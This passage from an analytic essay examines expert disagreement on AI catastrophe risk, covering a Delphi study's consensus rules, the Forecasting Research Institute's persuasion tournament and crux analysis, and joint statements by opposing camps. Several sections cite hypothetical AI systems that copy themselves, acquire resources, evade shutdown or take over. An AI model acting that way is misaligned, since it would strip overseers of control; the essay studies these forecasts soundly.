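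The paper's methods section gives that rule, but the supplement sets the second threshold at 50 percent, and the figure captions mention only the first test. The difference matters, as four hypothetical panels of 100 experts show.

| Ratings | Median | Within one point | On the median | Result under the 60% rule | Result under the 50% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 fours, 65 fives | 5 | 100% | 65% | Consensus | Consensus |
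| 45 fours, 55 fives | 5 | 100% | 55% | No consensus | Consensus |
| 12 threes, 20 fours, 68 fives | 5 | 88% | 68% | No consensus | No consensus |
| 30 twos, 40 threes, 30 fours | 3 | 100% | 40% | No consensus | No consensus |

Experts reached consensus on 81 percent of the pairs of actor and risk with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14 percent of those with a median rating of "moderately vulnerable". Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable and diverge on the moderate cases.

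Part of that gap may be due to arithmetic. Because the scale stops at 5, a median of 5 means that at least half the experts chose 5, so the pair has nearly passed the second test already. A median of 3 doesn't require half the experts to choose 3, as the last panel shows. The end of the scale also hides differences, since an expert who thinks the public is very exposed and one who thinks it is hopelessly exposed both choose 5.

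The first test is harder to pass at the extremes, because only two ratings lie within a point of 5, compared with three within a point of 3. So if the researchers counted consensus as the captions describe, the 14 percent is good evidence of real disagreement, because it would mean that in most of the middling cases more than a tenth of the experts chose either end of the scale. If they used both tests, many of those cases may have failed even though nearly everyone was within a point of the median.

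Saeri and colleagues applied no consensus rule to severity. Each expert had given a distribution over five levels, and the researchers considered it misleading to reduce that to one rating and test how many experts shared it. This is a sensible reason, but it means the study's most quoted figures are averages, and the researchers don't claim that the experts agreed on them. An average of 21.5 percent could come from a panel where everyone is near 20 percent, or from one where a fifth of the experts say 90 percent and the rest say about 4. Publishing the share of experts above 10 percent for each risk would help readers tell these apart.

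### Where disagreement stayed

After three rounds, the experts still differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe, even though their severity scores clustered around "substantial". They disagreed more about risks without past cases to count, such as misalignment and power centralisation, than about risks such as cybercrime.

They did not agree on priorities either. When asked to pick the three of 24 risks that concerned them most, 26.8 percent included weapons and cyberattacks, and no other risk was picked more often. If everyone had picked at random, each risk would have been among the picks of 12.5 percent. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth in these picks but twentieth by severity, perhaps because here everyone could choose from all 24 risks.

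Saeri and colleagues call the disagreement about vulnerability largely empirical, since better evidence could in principle show who is exposed to what, and the disagreement about responsibility largely normative. They give the example of whether companies that supply computing power should answer for harm from many AI systems interacting. The answer depends on how one weighs direct and distant causes.

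The experts' comments suggest that many of these disputes were at least partly about definitions. One panellist rejected the group's view that users are highly vulnerable to attacks on AI systems. He accepted that users suffer the harm, but thought only developers and the organisations deploying AI were exposed to the attack, a disagreement that more data about attacks would not settle. Another rated governments and regulators "minimally responsible" for fraud because their job is to make others deal with it, just as a judge is not responsible for crime. The study's definition of responsibility combined obligation, capability and causal influence, so two people could agree on all three and still give different ratings.

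The severity question had a similar weakness. Several comments put the catastrophic threshold at $20 billion a year, presumably by spreading $100 billion over the five years. On that reading, ordinary online fraud already counts as catastrophic. An expert who pictured a single disaster would give a much lower figure, even if they agreed with the others about fraud.

Experts rated different harms under AI welfare, the possible mistreatment of systems that can suffer. None of the ten kinds of harm covered harm to an AI system, and no actor on the list represented one. The instructions told experts to use the column on human and civil rights and "adjust for AI systems where appropriate". Some then rated harm to machines, while others rated harm to people from treating machines as conscious. One expert thought the risk was almost certainly nothing, but saw a tiny chance of more suffering than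 all factory farming has caused. Saeri and colleagues left these ratings out of their main figures and caution against reading the low scores as a judgment that the subject is unimportant.

### Who moved between rounds

The paper reports ratings from the end of the process and does not compare the first round with the last. Readers therefore can't tell whether the agreement on vulnerability grew through the exchange or existed from the start. Someone could work this out from the researchers' public data, and the analysis should include the 58 experts who did not finish.

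The published comments show that some experts changed their ratings, and why. One raised their rating of the education sector from "minimally" to "highly" vulnerable to interacting AI systems after reading others' comments. Their new rationale cited tutoring bots, private student records and schools with weak IT departments, which looks like a response to arguments. Another raised several ratings despite knowing that the group's were low, which conformity can't explain.

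Others did not change their ratings. One conceded that a rating "may not be consensus" but kept it, arguing that no company has a reliable way to check facts at scale.

Most of the quoted changes with a clear direction were upwards. This may be chance, since the researchers chose the excerpts for clarity and variety. But the feedback could also push answers upwards. People who see a serious danger have a scenario to describe, while people who see little danger may write nothing, so the feedback would contain mostly reasons for concern. Organisers could check for this.

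### Objections and answers

The panel's views may not be typical of experts. Of 826 people approached directly or nominated by a colleague, 163 (20 percent) completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. Panel members rated the areas they specialised in, where their concern may be highest. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge these limitations, but reply that comparing 24 technical risks requires knowledge that general forecasters lack, and that the panel's estimates are within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms.

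The second answer is only partly reassuring, because the platform question they cite concerns 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses, which is a different event. And if an estimate of 20 percent is compatible with a true figure of 2 percent, it gives little support to the claim that a risk exceeds 10 percent. This undercuts how MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* uses the results, since it argues that most established risk management frameworks would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable".

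Another objection concerns the threshold, which counted $100 billion in losses as much as a million deaths. One panellist pointed out that a million software engineers on $100,000 a year would lose that much if they were out of work for one year, even if society as a whole were flourishing. The researchers concede that their thresholds may not be equivalent, and think permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. They needed a single scale for very different risks, so they adapted existing scales and tested the result on six experts.

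That trial led Saeri and colleagues to raise the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. The change left a gap between the two amounts, and the panellist who gave the software engineers example also asked which level to choose for a loss in that range. The researchers propose a separate Delphi study to agree on a better scale.

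The forecaster Vasco Grilo raised a different problem in a comment on Slattery's *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), which announced the results. He asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk instead of only AI. If they would change little, AI may just have become involved in dangers that existed anyway. A panellist had raised a similar point during the study, asking whether harm was absolute or relative to a world without AI. The wording of the study's question did not specify which.

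### A panel that did not converge

Anonymous rounds don't always produce agreement. For the Delphi study *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (2015), Crystal Boddie and colleagues asked specialists how likely a large-scale biological attack was within ten years. The specialists' answers covered most of the range from impossible to certain, and did not converge after they saw one another's views.

The contrast with the RAND experiment may be due to what the experts could tell each other. Dalkey and Helmer's panel could break its problem into parts, such as the number of factories and the damage from one bomb, and correct each part. The chance of a biological attack depends heavily on people who hide their intentions, and a written comment gives the other experts little to check. Much of the dispute about AI catastrophe is similar because it depends on how companies and governments will behave.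 Saeri and colleagues recommend adversarial collaboration for disagreements that remained after their own rounds.

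## Tournaments and adversarial collaboration: does sustained argument change minds?

A Delphi panellist can read an opponent's comments but can't question her about them. The Forecasting Research Institute has run two projects that let people who disagreed about AI risk argue for weeks or months. Most of the disagreement remained at the end of both.

### The 2022 tournament

An ordinary forecasting tournament rewards accuracy, so the organisers have to wait for the outcome before they can score anyone. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that this suits existential risk badly, because feedback comes slowly and it is hard to find short-run events that track the long-run danger. The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, also gave people incentives to share their best arguments. Rose Hadshar,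 who described the tournament together with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, who went through four stages of deliberation. (Counts vary a little between publications.)

| Median forecast for 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that superforecasters and experts did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion. The two groups' forecasts were often closer on the near future. Superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but both dates were too late.

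Several readers and participants thought the tournament had not been a fair test of argument. The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that many participants had barely encountered the case for AI extinction risk before, and that they probably couldn't absorb it in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. One participant, Damien Laird, said his teammates commented less as the tournament went on. Another, Peter McCluskey, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted he had forgotten that smart people thought recent progress was mostly hype, and had not been ready to explain why he disagreed.

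### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants

The institute designed a follow-up partly to test these objections. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the full account. The journal *Risk Analysis* published an article on the project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in 2025.

The organisers chose participants because they disagreed. In the tournament, the eleven sceptics had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1 percent and given good reasons. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The eleven members of the "concerned" group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, had recommended many of them.

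The work lasted eight weeks, in April and May 2023. The sceptics began by reading a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important in history, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They had to summarise each other's views, then look for cruxes, meaning events by 2030 that would change their estimates. Moderators ran about 35 of these one-hour calls. They also started threads on an online forum and stepped in a few times when the tone became combative.

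The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics had extra reading and sessions, all presenting the case for concern. If they had doubted the danger only because they hadn't heard that case, the project should have changed their minds.

Participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with world output below $1 trillion a year or fewer than a million people alive.

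| | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

As a group, the sceptics hardly moved towards the other side. Their median forecast rose slightly while their mean fell. Five of them raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

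In the concerned group, six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one, but few of them attributed the change to persuasion. Three credited the much stronger reaction to AI from policymakers and the public after GPT-4's release that spring. One moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive, and one gave no reason. The sixth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, which could have come from the discussion. The project had no comparison group of people who followed the same news without talking to opponents, so nobody can say how much of the five-point fall would have happened anyway.

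### Did they understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement, including the critics' suggestion that the two sides hadn't engaged with each other's arguments.

At the end of the project, the organisers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups gave similar lists. Sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, that killing everyone is hard, and that theory deserves little weight without real examples. Concerned participants attributed much the same arguments to them. The sceptics likewise reported the other side's worries about fast progress, the difficulty of controlling AI systems and companies' incentives to be careless. Rosenberg and colleagues regard this as moderate evidence that misunderstanding was not the main problem.

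A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the concerned group's list began with the argument that survival requires many things to go right, but the sceptics' version of that list left it out. The omission could matter because this argument reverses the sceptics' own reasoning that extinction requires many things to go wrong. Five independent events with a 50 percent chance each have about a 3 percent chance of all happening, so the risk of extinction is about 3 percent if extinction requires all five, and about 97 percent if survival does. In the forum, a concerned participant with the pseudonym Teshi described this as the difference between reasoning from "default-success" and from "default-failure".

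However, the omission is weak evidence of misunderstanding. Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one concerned participant who made the argument in the final survey, and at least one sceptic had heard it on a call. The researchers do concede that there may be a deeper understanding than the ability to summarise, and that reaching it may take longer than eight weeks. Some participants still complained that the other side misunderstood them.

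### What a crux is worth

Another explanation was that the two groups expected different things to happen by 2030. To test it, participants and organisers produced about 250 ideas for cruxes. The organisers turned 33 into questions that took about ten minutes each and four into questions that took about an hour.

The event that would alarm someone most is often a poor crux. If AI systems killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1 to 1.3 percent. But the sceptics gave such incidents a chance of about 0.2 percent, so they expected to learn almost nothing from waiting to see whether they happened. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore use a measure called value of information, which counts both how much an answer would change someone's estimate and how likely that answer is.

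The calculation starts from three figures: a person's present estimate of the risk, the probability she gives the crux event, and her estimate of the risk if the event happens. These determine her estimate if it doesn't happen, because her two possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to her present one. If she expects her estimate to rise on average, she should raise it now.

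For example, a concerned participant puts the risk at 25 percent and gives an event a 20 percent chance. She would lower her estimate to 6.2 percent if the event happened, so if it doesn't, her estimate must rise to (25 − 0.2 × 6.2)/0.8, or 29.7 percent. A sceptic puts the risk at 1 percent and also gives an event a 20 percent chance. He would raise his estimate to 3.37 percent if the event happened, so if it doesn't, his estimate must fall to 0.41 percent.

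In percentage points, the concerned participant expects to move about eight times as far as the sceptic. But Rosenberg and colleagues think a change from 0.1 to 0.2 percent is often more significant than one from 15 to 18 percent, so they measure movement on a logarithmic scale. With p for the present estimate and q for the new one, their published figures match this formula for the size of a move:

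q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The value of information is the average of this over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely each answer is. To compare this value across people, the researchers divide it by the value of a perfect question, one that would reveal whether AI will cause the catastrophe.

| | Concerned participant | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 25% | 1% |
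| If the event happens (20% chance) | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| If it doesn't (80% chance) | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Average move | 7.5 points | 0.9 points |
| Share of a perfect question's value | about 5% | about 9.5% |

The researchers chose these examples to illustrate that the median value of participants' own best questions was 5.3 percent of a perfect question's value in the concerned group and 9.5 percent among the sceptics. But the best question varied from person to person. Among the questions that resolve by 2030, the best one for the concerned group as a whole had a median value of 2.4 percent, and the best one for the sceptics had a median value of about 1 percent.

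A question is useless as a crux if neither answer would change the person's estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of Eve, who puts the risk at 3 percent and sees a 15 percent chance of a cyberattack that kills or injures at least a hundred people by 2030. Her risk estimate would be 3 percent with or without the attack, so the question's value as a crux is zero.

Six of the questions had no value for the median member of either group. They included whether the American economy would grow by an average of 4 percent a year until 2030, whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before release, and whether the two American parties would come to differ sharply on AI. People often treat these subjects as central to the dispute. The wording may explain some of the six results. Both groups thought it important whether AI systems tend to seek resources and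 self-preservation whatever their goals, but a question about four published demonstrations of this changed hardly anyone's view, partly because participants thought such papers would be easy to produce.

The table shows some of the other answers. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may come from different people. "Alignment" here means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

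| Event by 2030 | Chance (concerned) | Risk if it happens (concerned) | Chance (sceptics) | Risk if it happens (sceptics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster's extinction estimate reaches 5% | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
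| Major powers fight a declared war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |

Of the questions that resolve by 2030, the most valuable for each group was whether people who reason like them would change their minds. The concerned group would learn most if alignment researchers changed their minds, which would not alter the median sceptic's view at all. The sceptics would learn most if superforecasters changed theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably assumed that people they trust would change their minds only if convincing new evidence had appeared, rather than planning simply to follow their peers.

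The sceptics' low estimates also limited how much they could expect the answer to any question to change their minds. It would be inconsistent for someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent to see more than a 10 percent chance of later putting it at 1 percent or higher, because a 10 percent chance of a 1 percent risk already amounts to 0.1 percent.

### When an answer brings two people closer

A question can be informative to two people without reducing their disagreement. Suppose the concerned participant and the sceptic in the worked example were considering the same event, and both gave it a 20 percent chance. Their estimates are now 24 points apart. If the event happens, the gap shrinks to 2.8 points, and if it doesn't, the gap grows to 29.3. The expected gap is therefore still 24 points (0.2 × 2.8 + 0.8 × 29.3).

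This is true of every crux to which both people give the same probability, provided the same person has the higher estimate after either answer. Call the probability of the event c, the concerned participant's two possible estimates a₁ and a₀, and the sceptic's b₁ and b₀. The expected gap is

c(a₁ − b₁) + (1 − c)(a₀ − b₀) = [c·a₁ + (1 − c)a₀] − [c·b₁ + (1 − c)b₀]

The brackets on the right contain the two people's present estimates, so the expected gap equals the present one. If one of the answers would reverse which person has the higher estimate, the expected gap is larger than the present one, because the reversed difference adds to the gap instead of offsetting part of it.

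We can therefore expect a crux to bring people together only if they disagree about how likely it is. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example in which Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1 percent and Bob at 40 percent. Both would say 90 percent if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1 percent if it didn't. Alice gives such growth a 1 percent chance and Bob gives it 44 percent. Their disagreement about extinction comes from their disagreement about growth, so they will almost agree by 2030, whatever happens.

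The researchers measure this with value of discrimination, which is two people's present disagreement minus the disagreement they should expect once they know the answer to the crux. They again measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, in effect multiplying the gap between two probabilities by the gap between the logarithms of their odds. To weight the two possible answers, they combine the two people's probabilities for the crux using the geometric mean of odds. A positive value means the crux should narrow the disagreement. On this scale, too, a crux to which both people give the same probability can't have a positive value. In the example of the 24-point gap, the value is negative because the expected disagreement grows by about 30 percent.

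The Forecasting Research Institute argues that people who disagree a lot probably won't find a single question whose answer would greatly reduce their disagreement, because if one existed they would already disagree less. Alice and Bob are a counterexample, since they can't settle the question about growth by talking. But pairs like them must disagree a lot about the next few years, and the participants disagreed mostly about later decades.

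### The crux on dangerous capabilities

The most promising crux was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources effectively, and evade deactivation in the wild. METR, formerly ARC Evals, tests whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. One of the two versions of this question was the best at narrowing the disagreement for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The next best question, which came first for seven pairs, was whether an AI would, without being asked, write and deploy software better than itself at writing AI software.

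Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the effect with the pair in the middle of the ranking, whom they call by the pseudonyms Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find all three abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk estimate now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Estimate if they find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Estimate if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

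Combining the two chances in the top row using the geometric mean of odds gives 22.2 percent. Weighting the two later gaps by that chance gives an average of 21.7 points, one point less than the current gap. The report gives 21.48 points, a fall of about 5 percent, apparently because the researchers applied the percentage from their logarithmic measure to the gap in points. By either calculation, one of the best cruxes from eight weeks of work reduces the disagreement by about a twentieth.

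Yael shouldn't expect even that reduction. The average gap is still 22.7 points when weighted by her own 31.5 percent probability that evaluators will find something. The expected reduction comes entirely from giving some weight to Blake's lower probability.

Resolving this crux would not bring the groups to a middle position either. If evaluators found the abilities, which the sceptics thought very unlikely, the sceptics would raise their median estimate tenfold, but only to 1 percent. Most of the expected narrowing comes from the case where evaluators don't find the abilities. The concerned group would then be somewhat less worried, because years of progress would have passed without the abilities appearing. Finding them would alarm only some of the concerned group, who thought it would shorten the time left to prepare. Others thought that catching the danger in a test would show that the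 tests work.

The deadline for resolving the question is 31 December 2030. Evaluators would have to find all three abilities, so a model that only copies itself in a test wouldn't qualify. People could still dispute the result. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement asked what counts as evading deactivation. It could mean running several copies that restart one another, or breaking into secure private computing clusters, which he thought would take a team of human engineers. One sceptic, James, objected that a model might have the three abilities "only barely". Governments that want to tie a policy to such a finding would need to settle these points beforehand.

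Other cruxes would widen the disagreement. Riley, a concerned participant, put the risk at 30 percent and would lower that to 15 percent if the named alignment researchers halved their estimates, or raise it to 33.8 percent if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, would stay at one in a billion either way. Both thought the researchers probably wouldn't change their minds, so the most likely result is that Riley becomes more worried and Claire's estimate doesn't change.

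All these figures depend on people correctly predicting how they would react, and there are signs that they can't do this well. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on the question about AI killing growing numbers of people, their median estimate of the risk in that case was 37 percent. When they spent about an hour on it, the median was 17 percent, and individual answers ranged from 6 to 90 percent. Most of the concerned participants also said that new AI policies would make little difference to their estimates. Yet during the project, three participants in this group lowered their estimates because of the attention AI was getting from policymakers.

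The researchers also asked about each crux separately, but several surprises combined might move people much further than any one of them, particularly as some would tend to occur together. A later project from the institute, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), could help with this, since it asked experts to build simplified networks of linked forecasting questions about AI risk.

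### The next thousand years

The evidence was stronger for the third explanation, that the groups disagree about what will happen after 2030. Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics put the chance at 90 percent and the concerned group at 88 percent. But when the organisers asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three sceptics answering "never".

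At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale.

| When one of these outcomes occurs | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

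From the last row, Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the concerned group puts the chance of a severe outcome within a thousand years at 40 percent and the sceptics put it at 30 percent. (The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than 30 because each is a separate median.)

The question differs from the original in both its deadline and the harms it covers. For an existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's final median was about 170 times the sceptics'. For the wider set of harms by the same date, it was less than five times as high, but the gap grew from about 20 percentage points to 27. The gap in points shrank only when the organisers extended the deadline, because the sceptics put most of their risk after 2100.

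The agreement is real but easy to exaggerate. At least three-quarters of the concerned participants gave humanity a lower chance of avoiding all these outcomes than the median sceptic did. People who expect a disaster before 2100 also have a much more urgent reason to act than people who expect it some time in the next millennium.

The groups remained furthest apart on whether AI would deliberately kill everyone by 2100, which the concerned group put at 12 percent and the sceptics at 0.02 percent. The sceptics were more worried about some other outcomes. They gave a 4 percent chance that people misusing AI would cause a large fall in well-being by 2100, compared with 2 percent in the concerned group. They also thought it much more likely that people would build powerful AI but not deploy it widely, giving this a 20 percent chance compared with the concerned group's 4 percent.

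Agreeing on a forecast of events wouldn't always have brought participants closer on risk, because they interpreted the same event differently. The organisers asked what it would mean for the risk of existential catastrophe if the world economy grew by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070. Ten participants thought this would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely and four saw no effect. Some saw such growth as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. Both groups included supporters of each view.

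### Different ways of reasoning

Rosenberg and colleagues' last explanation was that the groups disagree about more than AI. Both accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims were extraordinary. The sceptics thought it extraordinary that AI would wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it extraordinary that humans would survive alongside something smarter than they are, since many large mammals died out after humans arrived. The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, and the concerned group distrusted historical averages for a technology with no precedent.

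This explanation fits how little people trusted the other side's experts, but the evidence for it comes mostly from the researchers' reading of the discussion. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether the concerned group favours long theoretical arguments in general or only about AI, which might be special pleading. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why the past is a poor guide, so the group may make long arguments because its position requires them, not because it prefers theory. The project covered only one topic, so it can't show whether the group favours such arguments in general.

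The first reader also argued that if an argument can't persuade intelligent people with a good forecasting record, it is probably not good enough to outweigh the poor record of long arguments about the future. This is a reasonable challenge to the concerned group, who had every chance to make their case. It would be stronger if the sceptics' records covered much more than short-run geopolitical questions.

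Persistent disagreement doesn't prove that anyone reasoned badly. The mathematician Robert Aumann showed that ideally rational people can't knowingly keep disagreeing if they start from the same prior beliefs. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes that assumption as problematic in practice, and the 22 participants didn't meet it, since they began with very different views of how fast the world changes. They then received many arguments but little new evidence about future AI. Rosenberg and colleagues also mention less flattering explanations, such as social incentives and personality, but didn't test them.

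### Argument in other disputes

Scientists who have tried adversarial collaboration report more change in beliefs, though rarely a full conversion. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted 87 people from 18 projects, mostly in psychology and economics, and 29 people from 13 projects replied. About 34 percent said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24 percent reported no change, and 41 percent gave answers the researchers classed as "complicated". A typical complicated answer was that each side's theory held under different conditions.

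Even these scientists more readily noticed change in their opponents. Five complained that the other side hadn't moved far enough given the results, and nobody said that the results favoured the other side. All the respondents came from projects that were published or close to it. People whose collaborations collapsed didn't reply, and the survey relied on participants' memories of their own beliefs. So 34 percent is probably too high for adversarial collaborations in general.

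The comparison with AI risk is still useful because the scientists worked together to design a study that both sides accepted as fair, and then saw the results. Arbiters helped them settle disputes over design, and one arbiter analysed the data without knowing which condition was which, to avoid favouring either side. The AI participants could only write down questions for 2030. An adversarial collaboration on AI could come closer to what the scientists did if it tested a narrower claim on existing systems, such as whether training a model to pursue goals makes it resist being switched off. The sceptics said that real demonstrations would persuade them more than theory, so they would have a reason to take part.

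AI might make adversarial collaborations easier to run. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues applied it to a dispute among psychologists. The opponents could test that dispute with an experiment, so it is a poor guide to whether the same help would work for forecasts about 2100.

Argument can change firmly held beliefs when there are facts to point to. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier experiments in which people discussed a conspiracy theory with a conversational AI that used evidence to answer their particular reasons for believing it. Their belief fell substantially, and the effect lasted. An AI that debunks a conspiracy theory can cite records of what happened, but no records exist of how a much more capable AI would behave. The sceptics and the concerned group also already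 agreed on many of the available facts.

Public events are a weaker test of persuasion. The audience at the Harvard event described earlier was very worried before anyone spoke. It included so few sceptics that even a large change in its views would be poor evidence of how argument affects people who think the risk is one in a thousand.

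## Writing a text that opponents can sign

Eight weeks of argument hardly moved the sceptics' forecasts. But people can sign a joint text without changing their forecasts at all, provided the drafters choose the right sentences. Vera and Tom, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 and 1 percent, could both sign any of these:

- "Developers should report serious accidents to a regulator." This names an action but leaves out the reasons, on which Vera and Tom differ.
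- "Today's AI systems should not control nuclear weapons." Vera and Tom disagree about the systems of 2040, which the sentence doesn't cover.
- "If AI systems begin to improve themselves without human help, companies should tell the government." Vera may expect this within five years and Tom may expect it never to happen.
- "Companies should develop AI responsibly." Vera thinks this rules out training larger models, and Tom thinks it doesn't.

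Each of the first three sentences commits its signers to something fairly definite. The sentence about responsible development commits Vera and Tom to almost nothing, because each can take it to mean their own policy.

### Agreeing on particulars

Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, described how people in legal disputes who disagree on principles can still agree on a result and a fairly narrow explanation for it. For example, two judges might agree that a factory must compensate an injured worker, although one cares about fairness and the other about preventing accidents. When people disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular, which is the opposite of making a text vaguer until everyone accepts it.

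Such agreements could also help AI researchers who worry mainly about present harms work with those who worry mainly about later, more capable systems. Both groups might want rules against AI-generated disinformation, the first to protect the next election and the second because a society that can't tell true from false will respond badly to any later danger. Limits on AI systems that steer people's opinions would also appeal to opponents of commercial surveillance and to anyone who fears that one group could use AI to impose its values permanently.

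It makes sense to set a dispute aside if it can't be resolved for now and the two sides share a practical problem that can't wait. A dispute may be unresolvable for now because decisive evidence won't arrive soon or because there isn't time to argue it through. People disagree about whether AI policy involves a problem that can't wait, and anyone who sees no urgency has good reason to keep arguing.

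Two historical cases offer some support for a united front. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s agreed closely on concrete policy goals and kept in touch with policymakers and Soviet colleagues. Their work helped prepare the 1972 treaty that limited those systems. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled in public in 2003 and left people with a caricature of their field. These cases illustrate how unity might help, but two selected examples are not enough to tell how often it does.

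An incompletely theorized agreement can also break without warning, because nobody has worked out exactly which cases it covers. Suppose Vera and Tom's reporting law passes, and a developer then finds that a model tried to copy itself during a test but failed. Vera would call that a serious accident and Tom wouldn't, so the regulator would have to settle the dispute they had avoided. The two may also have agreed too early, since they might have found a policy they both preferred if they had kept talking.

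The worst outcome is an agreement on principles so broad that no policy follows from them. AI ethics already has many such agreements. The signatories stop discussing their differences and gain nothing in return. A certification scheme that names specific safety tests is much harder to agree on than "responsible development", but a company can pass or fail those tests.

### AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

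Two widely read works from April 2025 have come to represent opposite expectations about AI. In *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others described AI progress accelerating rapidly once AI systems automate AI research. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

Larsen and Kapoor attended a two-day workshop in July 2025 with the researcher Nicholas Carlini. The participants tried to find strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised when they failed. Carlini then wrote a first draft based on his conversations with all five authors, who rewrote it until they were satisfied it represented their views. Asterisk published the result, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in November 2025.

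Many of the article's eleven points of agreement depend on the term "strong AGI", which the article defines as systems that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans.

| | What both sides accept | Limit or condition | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI is a normal technology | Before strong AGI | How long that period will last |
| 2 | Strong AGI would not be normal | If people build and deploy it within a decade | Whether they will |
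| 3 | AI will match experts on most existing benchmarks | Next few years | How far scores predict real work |
| 4 | AI may still fail at simple tasks, such as booking a flight | To the end of 2029 | How soon after that it will become reliable |
| 5 | AI will matter at least as much as the internet | A minimum only | How much more it will matter |
| 6 | AI alignment is unsolved | Mainly current systems | Whether other controls would work on strong AGI |
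| 7 | AI must not control critical systems | Current systems | Whether people could hand over control later |
| 8 | Developers should be open about safety and accept audits | – | – |
| 9 | Governments should build technical expertise | – | – |
| 10 | The spread of AI through the economy is good | "Generally" | How fast advanced AI would spread |
| 11 | A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous | If one occurs | Whether self-improving AI would cause one |

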